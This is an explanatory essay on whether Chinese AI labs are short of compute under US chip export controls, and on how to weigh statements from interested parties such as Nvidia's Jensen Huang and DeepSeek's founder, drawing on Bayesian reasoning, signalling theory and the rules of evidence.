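# Weighing interested testimony on whether Chinese AI labs are short of compute

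## What it means to say Chinese AI labs are short of compute

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. These export controls set off a long public argument over whether Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, how much a shortage holds them back, and whether the controls are the reason. The participants include executives of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, along with US officials, policy analysts, American AI companies and the heads of the Chinese labs. Nearly all of them gain or lose by what governments and the public come to believe.

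Two of the best-known statements seem to contradict each other. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said "The export control was a failure", arguing that it had spurred Chinese firms to develop faster (Semafor, *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’*, 2025). In 2026 Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, told investors that every gap with the US in talent, models and applications came down to computing power. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* took the remark from minutes of the meeting, which neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed.

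Huang's claim that the controls failed and the claim by Liang, the head of China's best-known AI startup, that everything comes down to a lack of chips could both be right. Huang was judging a policy, largely by its effect on Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, while Liang was describing what his own industry has to work with. To check both claims, it helps to specify what a lab would be short of, and for what purpose.

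### Compute and its uses

Compute is processing capacity, which mostly means AI chips running for some period of time. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do a very large number of simple multiplications at once. How much work a lab gets out of its chips depends on how many it has, how fast each one is, how many hours it runs, and how much of that time it spends calculating instead of waiting for data. One new chip can do the work of several old ones, so people often convert a mixed collection into the equivalent number of chips of one generation. According to the minutes of Liang's meeting, DeepSeek's compute was equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series GPUs, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

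Labs use compute in three main ways. Training is the computation that produces a model. The lab runs text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and corrects the numbers slightly after each batch. A common rule of thumb for the cost is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one, and the parameters are those the model actually uses for each token (its "active" parameters). According to the minutes, Liang put the largest models at roughly 800 billion active parameters and China's most advanced at tens of billions, about a tenfold gap. By the rule of thumb, a model ten times larger needs ten times the compute if it trains on the same text. If the lab also gives it ten times as much text, it needs a hundred times the compute.

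Labs also run smaller training runs as experiments, to test an idea before using it in a large run. A lab with few chips has to test fewer ideas, or test them on models so small that the results may not carry over to larger ones. This kind of shortage is probably the hardest for an outsider to detect, because outsiders can't see which experiments a lab would have run with more chips.

Inference is the computation that runs a finished model for its users. It takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, so the total grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. A lab that is short of compute for inference has to limit use, raise prices or make users wait, and customers notice. Training now requires a lot of inference too, because in reinforcement learning, a standard part of training, the model produces many attempts at a problem and the lab trains it on how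 well they score.

A lab can be short of compute for one of these uses and have enough for another, partly because they need different hardware. A large training run uses thousands of chips together for weeks, and the chips must constantly exchange data over fast links. For inference, a company can split its users among many small groups of chips that run mostly independently, so slower chips with weaker links may work well.

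In November 2026, days after the US tightened its rules, executives at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, described different effects on inference and training. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) covers their comments on the company's earnings call. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, told analysts that Tencent saw no impact on its cloud business, because that business mostly runs inference and could do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese-made chips. Martin Lau, the president, said the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would now take longer to train, and added, "It sets everyone back in China." A report that quoted only one of them could conclude that Tencent has enough compute or that it does not, depending on which one it quoted.

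Having chips that are good enough is also different from having enough of them. In the same week, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that his company's own chips could already support training very large models, but he expected their production to ramp up only in 2027 or 2028.

A lab is compute-constrained if it could build or serve better models with more compute and the same money, staff and data. A lab with a twentieth of a rival's chips is not constrained by this test if it has no good use for more. An American lab with hundreds of thousands of chips may well be. Nvidia's other customers also want more chips than they can get. In August 2026 Huang said the company's growth would be "a lot higher" if nothing constrained it (TNW, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026).

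### Four claims that speakers run together

When someone says that China is short of compute, or that it isn't, they may be asserting or denying any of these:

1. Chinese labs have less compute than American ones.
2. More compute would give Chinese labs better models.
3. US export controls cause the shortage.
4. The export controls are wise.

Each of these claims needs different evidence. Whether Chinese labs have less compute can be settled by counting, though the counting is difficult in practice. Whether more compute would help depends on what a lab would do with extra chips, which might not be much if good data or experienced researchers were scarcer. Whether export controls cause the shortage depends on what would have happened without them, since Chinese labs might still have had less money to spend and might still have waited behind American buyers for chips. Whether the controls are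 wise depends on all of this and on other considerations, such as the sales that American firms lose, the help the rules give to Chinese chipmakers, and how much one fears the military uses of AI.

A listener could easily confuse the different claims in Liang's remarks. Liang is well placed to know how much compute DeepSeek has, and the minutes record an estimate that the company works with about a twentieth as much as its leading American rivals. Liang attributed the gap to restrictions on buying advanced chips and to China's smaller investment in AI. Liang also said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters even if it spent all its new funding, more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), on compute.

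If Washington had lifted every restriction the next morning, DeepSeek could have ordered the best chips on the market but, by its founder's account, would still have lacked the money for that model. Someone who used Liang's words to argue that US controls explain the gap would be right that DeepSeek has much less compute, but at least partly wrong about why. The effects of the controls and the lack of money are hard to separate, because controls can raise the price that Chinese buyers pay for each unit of compute, and investors may put less money into a lab that cannot spend it on good chips.

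Huang's remark, by contrast, is mainly a verdict on the export controls, which could be a mistake even if every Chinese lab were desperate for chips. That verdict also depends on what one thinks the controls are for. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes the rules, said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that their purpose was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. Someone who calls the controls a failure because Chinese companies release good chatbots, or because Huawei makes better chips, is applying a different standard.

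### The rules since October 2022

The US government has changed its export controls repeatedly, both tightening and loosening them, but speakers tend to say "the export controls" as if there were one rule with one date.

The first version of the US export controls, issued on 7 October 2022, required licences to export to China the most advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and certain equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data more slowly and so fell outside the limits. A second rule, effective on 17 November 2023, replaced the technical test with a simpler one that also covered those chips. It extended the licence requirement to more countries besides China, and applications for China faced a presumption of denial.

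Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less raw speed but fast memory, making it more useful for inference than training. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for that chip too. It began issuing licences in July, and in August it announced it would take 15% of the proceeds. Deliveries were slow to follow, and Nvidia recorded no H20 revenue from China in the quarter it reported that month, according to Fortune (2025).

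Later in 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200, a considerably stronger chip. The formal change took effect on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial. The conditions were strict:

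- shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of what its maker had shipped to customers in the United States;
- the exporter had to certify that no American order would suffer a delay;
- an independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips before export;
- the buyer had to screen the people who would use the chips remotely.

Technopolis News noted in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that the H200 chips had to pass through the United States, where the government could collect a 25% tariff on them. The policy did not cover Nvidia's more powerful B200.

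Deliveries of licensed chips to China started slowly and soon stopped. In February 2026 Nvidia had licences for small amounts but no revenue from them, Ma (2026) reported in *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China*. The first H200s arrived in the quarter that ended on 26 July, and TNW put them at less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. That is a lot of chips for Chinese labs, but only about 2% of Nvidia's announced data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that the shipments had stopped but did not say why or whether they would resume, according to the Reuters text in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang,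 who had resigned earlier that month, was back as chief executive on 23 November, Occhino (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*.

All these rules concerned where chips go, so a Chinese company could still rent time on Nvidia chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

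*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises the rule. Exporters anywhere in the world now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 rates just under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek's reported holdings are more than twenty times as large. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,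 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers.

A complete list of the rules would not show how much compute Chinese labs have, because the labs also use Chinese-made chips and some restricted chips reach China by diversion, that is, through third countries or front companies. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If that is even roughly right, licensed sales are a poor guide to the labs' total compute.

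The dates of the two statements also matter. Huang spoke a month after the H20 restriction took away Nvidia's main legal product for China. Liang spoke before most of the licensed H200 sales and before the rule on rented compute. The table lists each witness group's usual claim and the question it mostly addresses.

| Who speaks | Usual claim | Mostly about |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's executives | The controls failed, cost American firms a market and sped up Chinese chipmakers | Whether the controls are wise |
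| US officials who favour sales | Selling China some chips, on conditions, protects American leadership | Whether the controls are wise |
| US officials who favour restriction | Chinese labs need American chips, and the rules should close the remaining routes to them | What causes the shortage; whether the controls are wise |
| Analysts who favour strict controls | The shortage is real, and diversion and rented chips ease it | How much compute China has; what causes the shortage |
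| American AI companies that favour strict controls | Compute is a main American advantage, and the controls preserve it | Whether more compute would help; whether the controls are wise |
| DeepSeek's founder | The gap with the US comes down to compute | How much compute China has; whether more would help |
| Other Chinese AI companies | New restrictions slow the training of models, but Chinese chips can support the business | Whether more compute would help, and for which use |

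## How to weigh a statement from someone with a stake in the answer

Nvidia would sell more chips if Washington decided that the export controls had failed, so its CEO, Jensen Huang, has a motive to call them a failure, but he could still be right. People with a stake in a question often know the most about it. A reader who ignored all of them would have almost nobody left to ask about Chinese compute, so the reader has to judge how much to believe each one.

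### What a motive does to the evidence

Probability theory has a rule for changing one's mind on new evidence, called Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 75% chance of being true has odds of 3 to 1. When someone makes a statement in favour of a claim, the listener should update as follows:

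posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the listener's odds that the claim is true before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the speaker was equally likely to make the statement either way, so the listener learns nothing about the claim from hearing it.

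In an example with invented numbers, a listener starts with 1 to 1 odds that Chinese labs are short of compute. A lobbyist paid to campaign for stricter controls then tells the listener that they are. The lobbyist would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The ratio of those two figures is 1.5, so the listener's odds should rise to 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%.

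Suppose instead that the head of a Chinese lab admits the same thing, even though doing so would lose the lab customers. The lab head might admit it 50% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 10, so the listener's belief should rise from 50% to about 91%. The admission is much stronger evidence than the lobbyist's statement because the lab head, though less likely than the lobbyist to make the claim when it is true, is far less likely to make it when it is false.

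A motive to speak mostly raises the chance that someone will make a statement even if it is false. If the lobbyist had no stake, that chance might be 30% instead of 60%, and the ratio would be 3 instead of 1.5. A stronger motive could raise the chance to 90%, which would lower the ratio to 1 and leave the listener at 50%. The listener has reason to go below 50% only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

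The result also depends on how likely the listener thought the claim was beforehand. Someone who had given it only a 10% chance would end up at about 53% after the lab head's admission, so two reasonable people can give the same statement the same weight and still disagree.

Nobody can measure these percentages for a real executive or official, but medicine has some data on how much a stake can matter. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. The conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company reports weren't necessarily wrong, since companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising. But if the drugs were comparable, an unfavourable conclusion in a company's report should change a reader's opinion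 of the drug much more than a favourable one.

### Talk that costs nothing

Many public remarks about Chinese compute are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making them and the listener cannot check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk from someone with a stake can still carry some information, and that the amount depends on how far the speaker's interests diverge from the listener's.

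In Crawford and Sobel's model, a speaker knows some quantity that the listener doesn't and sends a message about it. The listener allows for the speaker's interests, then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by behaving differently, the speaker reveals only a range in which the quantity lies.

Suppose the severity of the chip shortage runs from 0 (none) to 1 (crippling), with every value equally likely at the outset. An official wants the strictness of some policy to match the severity exactly. An adviser, who knows the severity, wants the policy to be 0.1 stricter than that. Each dislikes large misses from their preferred policy much more than small ones. If the official believed exact figures, the adviser would always add 0.1 to the true severity, so the official cannot rely on exact figures.

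The adviser can still credibly say "mild" when the severity is below 0.3 and "serious" when it is above. The official then sets the policy at 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. An adviser who knows the severity is exactly 0.3 wants a policy of 0.4, which is halfway between those two policies, and so has no preference between the words. The adviser does better with "mild" at any lower severity and with "serious" at any higher one, and so gains nothing by lying. If the adviser's preferred policy differs from the official's by 0.25 or more, no dividing line removes the incentive to lie, and the official learns nothing from the adviser.

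A listener can therefore sometimes trust an interested speaker's rough conclusion without trusting the details, but only if the listener knows which way the speaker leans and roughly how far. This is easier to judge for a chip company than for a former official whose clients are undisclosed.

The model also has a single listener and a single kind of message. When Huang speaks in public, officials in Washington, customers in China and Nvidia's shareholders all hear him, and a claim that helps with one group may hurt with another. Speakers also risk much more by lying in some kinds of message than in others. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends the Sobel and Crawford model to speakers who use both kinds at once. A listed company risks almost nothing with an optimistic remark in an interview, but a false revenue figure in a financial filing can bring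 lawsuits and penalties, so the filing deserves more weight when the two disagree.

### Facts that someone can check

When a listener can check a statement, silence is also evidence. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can tell from the box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. He may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the full number, even when it is low.

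Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding data, the buyer assumes the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Bayes' rule gives a milder version of the same point. The lobbyist in the earlier example stays silent 10% of the time if the labs are constrained and 40% of the time if they are not. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, and should lower the listener's probability that the labs are constrained from 50% to 20%, a much bigger change than the lobbyist could have produced by speaking.

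The full argument from silence needs several conditions:

- the speaker knows the fact, and the listener knows that the speaker knows it;
- stating the fact costs the speaker nothing;
- someone can check the statement afterwards, and the speaker will not risk an outright lie.

Grossman points out that a patient can check which medical school a doctor attended, but nobody can check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because it isn't clear what "best" means. "The export control was a failure" has the same problem, because it isn't clear what "failure" means. Nvidia's figure for its sales of licensed chips to China is more like the claim about medical school, which can be checked.

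These conditions often fail for Chinese labs. Suppose a lab refuses to say how many advanced chips it has. By the apple argument the number must be embarrassing, but it could be embarrassingly low or high. A low number might put off customers and investors, and a high one might reveal that the lab had obtained restricted chips through diversion. If labs of both kinds keep quiet, their silence is almost no evidence of whether they are short of compute. Similarly, when Kress did not say whether Nvidia's shipments to China would resume, the company may have been hiding bad news, or it may not have known what the two governments would do next.

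Speakers sometimes keep quiet about good news too. Harbaugh and To (2005) study cases in which the listener already has some information about the speaker. Among people with good news, the weakest have the most to gain from reporting it, so an announcement can make the speaker look worse. They tested the idea by looking at which university teachers used titles such as "Dr" and "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi.

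### Admissions that hurt the speaker

American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for a statement against interest when the speaker is unavailable to testify. The statement must be so contrary to the speaker's financial or property interests, or expose the speaker to so much legal risk, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it to be true.

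The committee that proposed the exception explained in a note to the *Rules of Evidence* that people do not make statements that damage themselves unless they have good reason to think them true. The same reasoning applies to the lab head's 5%. The committee added that whether a statement really is against interest depends on the circumstances. Someone in police custody who admits guilt and names an accomplice may be trying to please the authorities, while the same words to an acquaintance would easily qualify as a statement against interest.

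*Williamson v. United States* (1994), a U.S. Supreme Court drug case, shows why one may have to weigh a statement part by part. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris confessed to transporting it but told an agent that it belonged to a man named Williamson. He withdrew part of his story within hours and later refused to testify. Prosecutors used his confession against Williamson. Writing for the Court, Justice O'Connor noted that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth" and held that only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker gain credibility from doing so.

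The justices disagreed about how far to take this. Justice Ginsburg and three others would have excluded everything Harris said, partly because the police had caught him with the drugs and he had little left to lose by admitting his part. Justice Kennedy and two others would have let in neutral remarks made alongside an admission, but not self-serving ones.

The head of a Chinese lab might say, "Our model is behind the best American ones because the United States won't sell us chips." Admitting that the model is behind goes against the lab's interest, but blaming the chips doesn't, since any lab that had fallen behind for other reasons would welcome the excuse. A reader who believes the second half of the sentence because the first half is credible makes the mistake that O'Connor warned about. Ginsburg's point also applies if public tests already show that the model is behind, because the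 lab head then loses little by admitting it.

A statement against the speaker's own interest is also weaker evidence when someone else reports it. Rule 805 requires each layer of hearsay to qualify for an exception separately. Liang's remarks come from unconfirmed minutes, so a reader has to ask whether he made them as well as whether they are true.

A small chance of a false report can make an admission much weaker evidence. Suppose the listener only reads about the lab head's admission, and the press always reports a real admission but also falsely reports one 10% of the time when there was none. The listener would then read of an admission 55% of the time if the labs are constrained and 14.5% of the time if they are not. The ratio falls from 10 to 3.8, so the listener should be 79% confident that the labs are constrained, instead of 91%.

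According to the committee note to a 2024 amendment of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, when a statement exposes its speaker to criminal liability, judges in criminal cases must also consider the speaker's likely motives and any independent evidence for or against the statement. For claims about chips, the independent evidence includes purchases and trade figures.

### When experts disagree, and when they agree

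Goldman's paper is about how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, how many other experts agree with each, how qualified judges rate them (including through credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson will find it difficult to judge experts' arguments directly, because they usually rest on claims that only an expert can check. But a layperson can notice when one expert keeps answering the other's points and gets no answers back. Goldman takes this as a modest sign of greater expertise. He puts less trust in quick, smooth replies, since a trained debater can produce those without knowing much.

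Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, by 2029 it should be fairly easy to tell whether Eddie Wu was right about when production of Alibaba's own chips would ramp up. But Goldman admits that a layperson can only occasionally find out how an expert's past claims turned out.

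Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. If A and B both make a claim, the likelihood ratio for the pair is

[P(A says it | true) / P(A says it | false)] × [P(B says it | A says it, true) / P(B says it | A says it, false)],

where the vertical bar means "given that". The first bracket is the ratio for A alone. If B repeats whatever A says, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and B adds nothing. Goldman points out that B doesn't need to be so slavish for this to happen. If B repeats A only 40% of the time, but is just as likely to do so when A is wrong as when A is right, the second bracket is still 1.

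Five lobbyists, each with a ratio of 1.5 like the one above, might make the same claim. If each formed a view from separate evidence, so that only the truth of the claim links what they say, their ratios multiply to about 7.6 and the listener should go from 50% to 88%. If four of them are repeating the fifth, the listener should stay at 60%, the level that one lobbyist's statement justifies. A witness who hears another's reasons, looks hard for flaws and would have objected on finding one adds less than an independent witness but more than one who only repeats.

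Ten articles that all rest on the minutes of Liang's meeting count as one source, and analysts who all cite one estimate of smuggled chips add little to it unless they have checked it. Agreement is also weaker evidence when people share a bias. Goldman mentions research fields whose members habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders because they all depend on the same funding. Agreement between people whose interests conflict is stronger evidence, because no single motive explains why both said the same thing.

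### Is it unfair to bring up motives?

One objection is that considering a speaker's stake is an ad hominem fallacy, because it attacks the speaker instead of answering what the speaker said. This is partly right, since people do dismiss good arguments by pointing out who pays for them. If Huang argued that the controls had helped Huawei and supported this with public sales figures, a reader could check the figures and decide whether the conclusion followed, and Nvidia's stake would be irrelevant to both steps.

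But much of what the witnesses say is assertion that a reader cannot check, rather than argument of that kind, and the reader has to decide whether to take their word for it. Goldman describes a person sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to someone nearby call out the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. It would be odd to call it a fallacy if he then stopped believing them. A motive to mislead is relevant because, like the blindfold, it weakens the link between what the speaker says and what is true.

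American courts accept this, within limits. Rule 607 lets any party attack a witness's credibility, but Rule 610 forbids using the witness's religious beliefs to do it. Reducing a ratio from 3 to 1.5 avoids the fallacy, which is to use personal facts unrelated to reliability or to conclude that a claim is false because someone profits from it.

Motive also matters a little when someone offers a proper argument. Milgrom's salesman never says anything false, but he chooses which facts to mention. A reader who has checked every figure in an interested party's case should still ask which figures are missing.

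*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) describes two broad ways of deciding whom to believe: assess the issue oneself, or assess the people who testify about it. Goldman chose to assess the people, because a layperson has no hope of settling most technical questions. A reader asking whether Chinese labs are short of compute can do some of both, because companies publish accounts and customs offices publish trade figures.

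### Five questions for every witness

1. What could the speaker know? Someone who cannot observe a fact will say the same thing whether it is true or false, so their ratio is close to 1 however honest they are. Liang can find out how many chips DeepSeek has. Huang knows what Nvidia shipped, but probably much less about what reached China through front companies.

2. What does the speaker gain by being believed? It could be money, but also votes, a government subsidy or an excuse for a disappointing product. The gain may come from only part of what the speaker says, in which case the rest needs less of a discount.

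3. Who was the audience? An executive might play down a shortage to customers who want reliable service, and play it up to a government that could provide cheaper chips or electricity.

4. What would a falsehood cost? A false statement to shareholders can lead to a lawsuit, and a false statement about next month's product will soon embarrass the person who made it. A mistaken opinion about what China would have done without export controls costs almost nothing, because nobody can prove it wrong.

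5. What has the speaker said when their interest pointed the other way? The Federal Rules of Evidence allow a witness accused of a recent motive to lie to answer with earlier statements that match the testimony. They also allow evidence that the source of a hearsay statement has said or done something inconsistent with it. What people do is relevant here as well as what they say. If a lab praised Chinese chips in public but paid a premium for smuggled Nvidia ones, the purchase would be better evidence of what it believed, because it cost money.

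## Nvidia's claim that the export controls failed

Since the spring of 2025, Jensen Huang has repeatedly said that the export controls drove Nvidia out of China, handed its customers to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and did not hold back Chinese AI. Nvidia's financial accounts can support the claim about lost sales. It is much harder for Nvidia to know whether the controls held back Chinese AI, because it sells chips and cannot see what Chinese labs would do with more of them.

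### The company's case

At the end of April 2025, Huang told reporters in Washington that China was "right behind us" in AI. In May, around the time he called the controls a failure, he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years. On Nvidia's earnings call on 28 May, he told investors that China already had the compute to train and deploy advanced models. He added that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". A senator read that line back to him in December 2026 (Decoding Fox News, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, 2026).

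In July 2025 Huang told Chinese state television that China's AI would keep advancing even without Nvidia, according to Geopolitechs (2025). That autumn he told institutional investors that Nvidia's share in China had fallen from 95% to zero (Citadel Securities, *Nvidias Jensen Huang on AI the Next Frontier of Growth*, 2025).

Huang gave the fullest version of this claim on 3 December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he told his host, John Hamre, that people had said China's AI industry would suffer without American chips, and that this "absolutely has not happened." Instead, he said, China's semiconductor industry had kept doubling.

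The argument behind these remarks, which is better than the slogans, is that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their main competitor. A chipmaker needs customers because sales pay for the next design and programmers write software for the chips people already use. While Nvidia had nearly the whole Chinese market, a Chinese rival could get little revenue or software. Once Nvidia was gone, Chinese labs had to buy from Huawei and make its chips work. In the meantime they got by with older chips, cheap electricity and cleverer software. On this account, the United States gave up billions of dollars in sales and strengthened a rival, without delaying Chinese AI enough to justify the loss.

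Huang cites 5G mobile networks as a precedent. He told CSIS that Huawei grew large by having a billion Chinese phone users to itself, then exported its equipment to the countries in China's Belt and Road programme. He expects Huawei to do the same with AI chips.

In the spring of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang why selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American ones, when Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products there for years and Chinese firms had still built successful products of their own. Huang replied that people can easily switch car brands, but moving software from one kind of chip to another takes a great deal of time and money. Patel had already pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip. Huang answered that models don't run better on the alternatives. They did not settle how much the difference in performance matters to a lab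 that cannot get Nvidia's chips.

Huang has also backed away from the boldest version of his claim. When Hamre asked him about his remark that China was winning the AI race, Huang called it "a very good headline" that had left out the explanation. He then said that the United States was generations ahead on chips and about six months ahead on the best models, but that China was well ahead on open-source ones. Readers can check the six-month figure against public tests of the models.

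### What a market share can show

Market share shows who supplies the chips but not how many they supply. Suppose China used to buy 100 units of compute a year, 95 from Nvidia and 5 from Chinese firms. Nvidia then leaves, and the Chinese firms double their output every year for three years, which is the pace Huang described at CSIS. They would now make 40 units a year. Nvidia's share would have fallen from 95% to zero, and Chinese labs would be getting 60% less new compute than before, though they probably wanted far more. Nvidia's share would have fallen just as far if Chinese firms had replaced every missing chip.

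Huang contrasted China's doubling with growth of 20 to 30% a year in the rest of the world's semiconductor industry, and said that at those rates China would soon catch up. But AI chips have been growing much faster than chips in general. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by about a fifth between the July and October quarters of 2026, a pace that would more than double it in a year. Revenue is only a rough guide to compute, but if Nvidia is also doubling every year, it isn't clear that China's industry is gaining on it.

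The US controls also may not explain the whole fall. Huang told CSIS that China had banned Nvidia as well, and he agreed with Hamre that Chinese chip companies get electricity at half price. Beijing wanted its own chip industry and was paying for one, so Huawei would probably have grown somewhat even if Nvidia had stayed in the market.

The claim "Absolutely has not happened" has the same problem. A Chinese lab that is six months behind might not be behind at all if it had had free access to Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is no better placed than anyone else to know whether that is so.

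### What Nvidia stands to gain

When the US government began requiring licences to export the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had a large stock of chips designed for China that it could not easily sell elsewhere. It took a $4.5 billion charge for the quarter. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the rule changed, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and told investors to expect about $8 billion less revenue in the next quarter. China, including Hong Kong, had brought in about $17 billion, or 13% of Nvidia's revenue, in the previous financial year.

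On its earnings call of 28 May 2025, Nvidia estimated that China's market for AI accelerators would grow to nearly $50 billion. That would be about 12% of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at the rate of the October 2026 quarter. Nvidia would not win the whole market, but even a small share would cover heavy spending on persuasion. The company gave $25 million towards President Trump's White House ballroom a month before the administration decided to allow sales of the H200, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Huang told House members that the donation and the decision were unrelated.

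Nvidia's disclosures to shareholders match its speeches about the harm to Nvidia. The company has warned in its filings that the controls damage its competitive position and push foreign customers towards its rivals, and it has listed Huawei as a competitor since early 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a risk but hardly ever for including one, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. The warnings are also about risks to Nvidia. The company has no duty to tell its shareholders whether DeepSeek has enough chips, and the warnings about lost sales would make sense whether or not it does.

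The H20 write-down deserves more trust than the $50 billion estimate. Nvidia first warned that the charge could reach $5.5 billion, then reported $4.5 billion, even though the larger figure would have strengthened its complaint to Washington. The $50 billion estimate is a forecast, and US securities law gives companies considerable protection when their forecasts turn out to be wrong.

Nvidia's accounts became somewhat harder to rely on in December 2026, when the company told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had found "material weaknesses" in its internal control over financial reporting and would file its quarterly report late. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts might go unnoticed. Dina reported in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026) that Nvidia also said PwC's audit of its controls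 could no longer be relied on and that senior management had failed to set an appropriate tone.

None of this shows that any sales figure is wrong. NPR reported that the findings came out of an investigation into Huang's actions. But Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips to China falls in the quarter whose report is late. Readers have reason to be a little less sure of that figure until Nvidia files the report, though it's still a better guide than an executive's remarks.

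### "Plenty of compute"

Huang made his strongest claims about Chinese compute to Patel. In The Transcript Desk's lightly edited transcript, *Jensen Huang*, Patel asked whether it would be dangerous for China to have the chips to train and run a model like Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity", and that China had that level of compute in abundance. He later said, "They already have plenty of compute."

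Huang argued that Chinese factories can make 7-nanometre chips, which he compared to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and that labs had trained most current models on Hopper chips. When Patel said that Huawei's 910C had between a third and a half of the H200's performance, Huang said that China could use twice as many. He added that power is cheap in China, so it matters less that weaker chips use more electricity for the same work, and that Huawei knows how to build networks and can connect many chips into one large computer.

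Cheap electricity makes it affordable to run many weak chips, but someone still has to make them. Patel repeatedly raised this point and the shortage of fast memory. Huang answered that Huawei had just had the best year in its history and had shipped "millions" of chips, far more than Anthropic has. That comparison counts slow and fast chips equally. Nvidia is also poorly placed to know how much compute Anthropic uses, since Anthropic does much of its work on chips from Google and Amazon.

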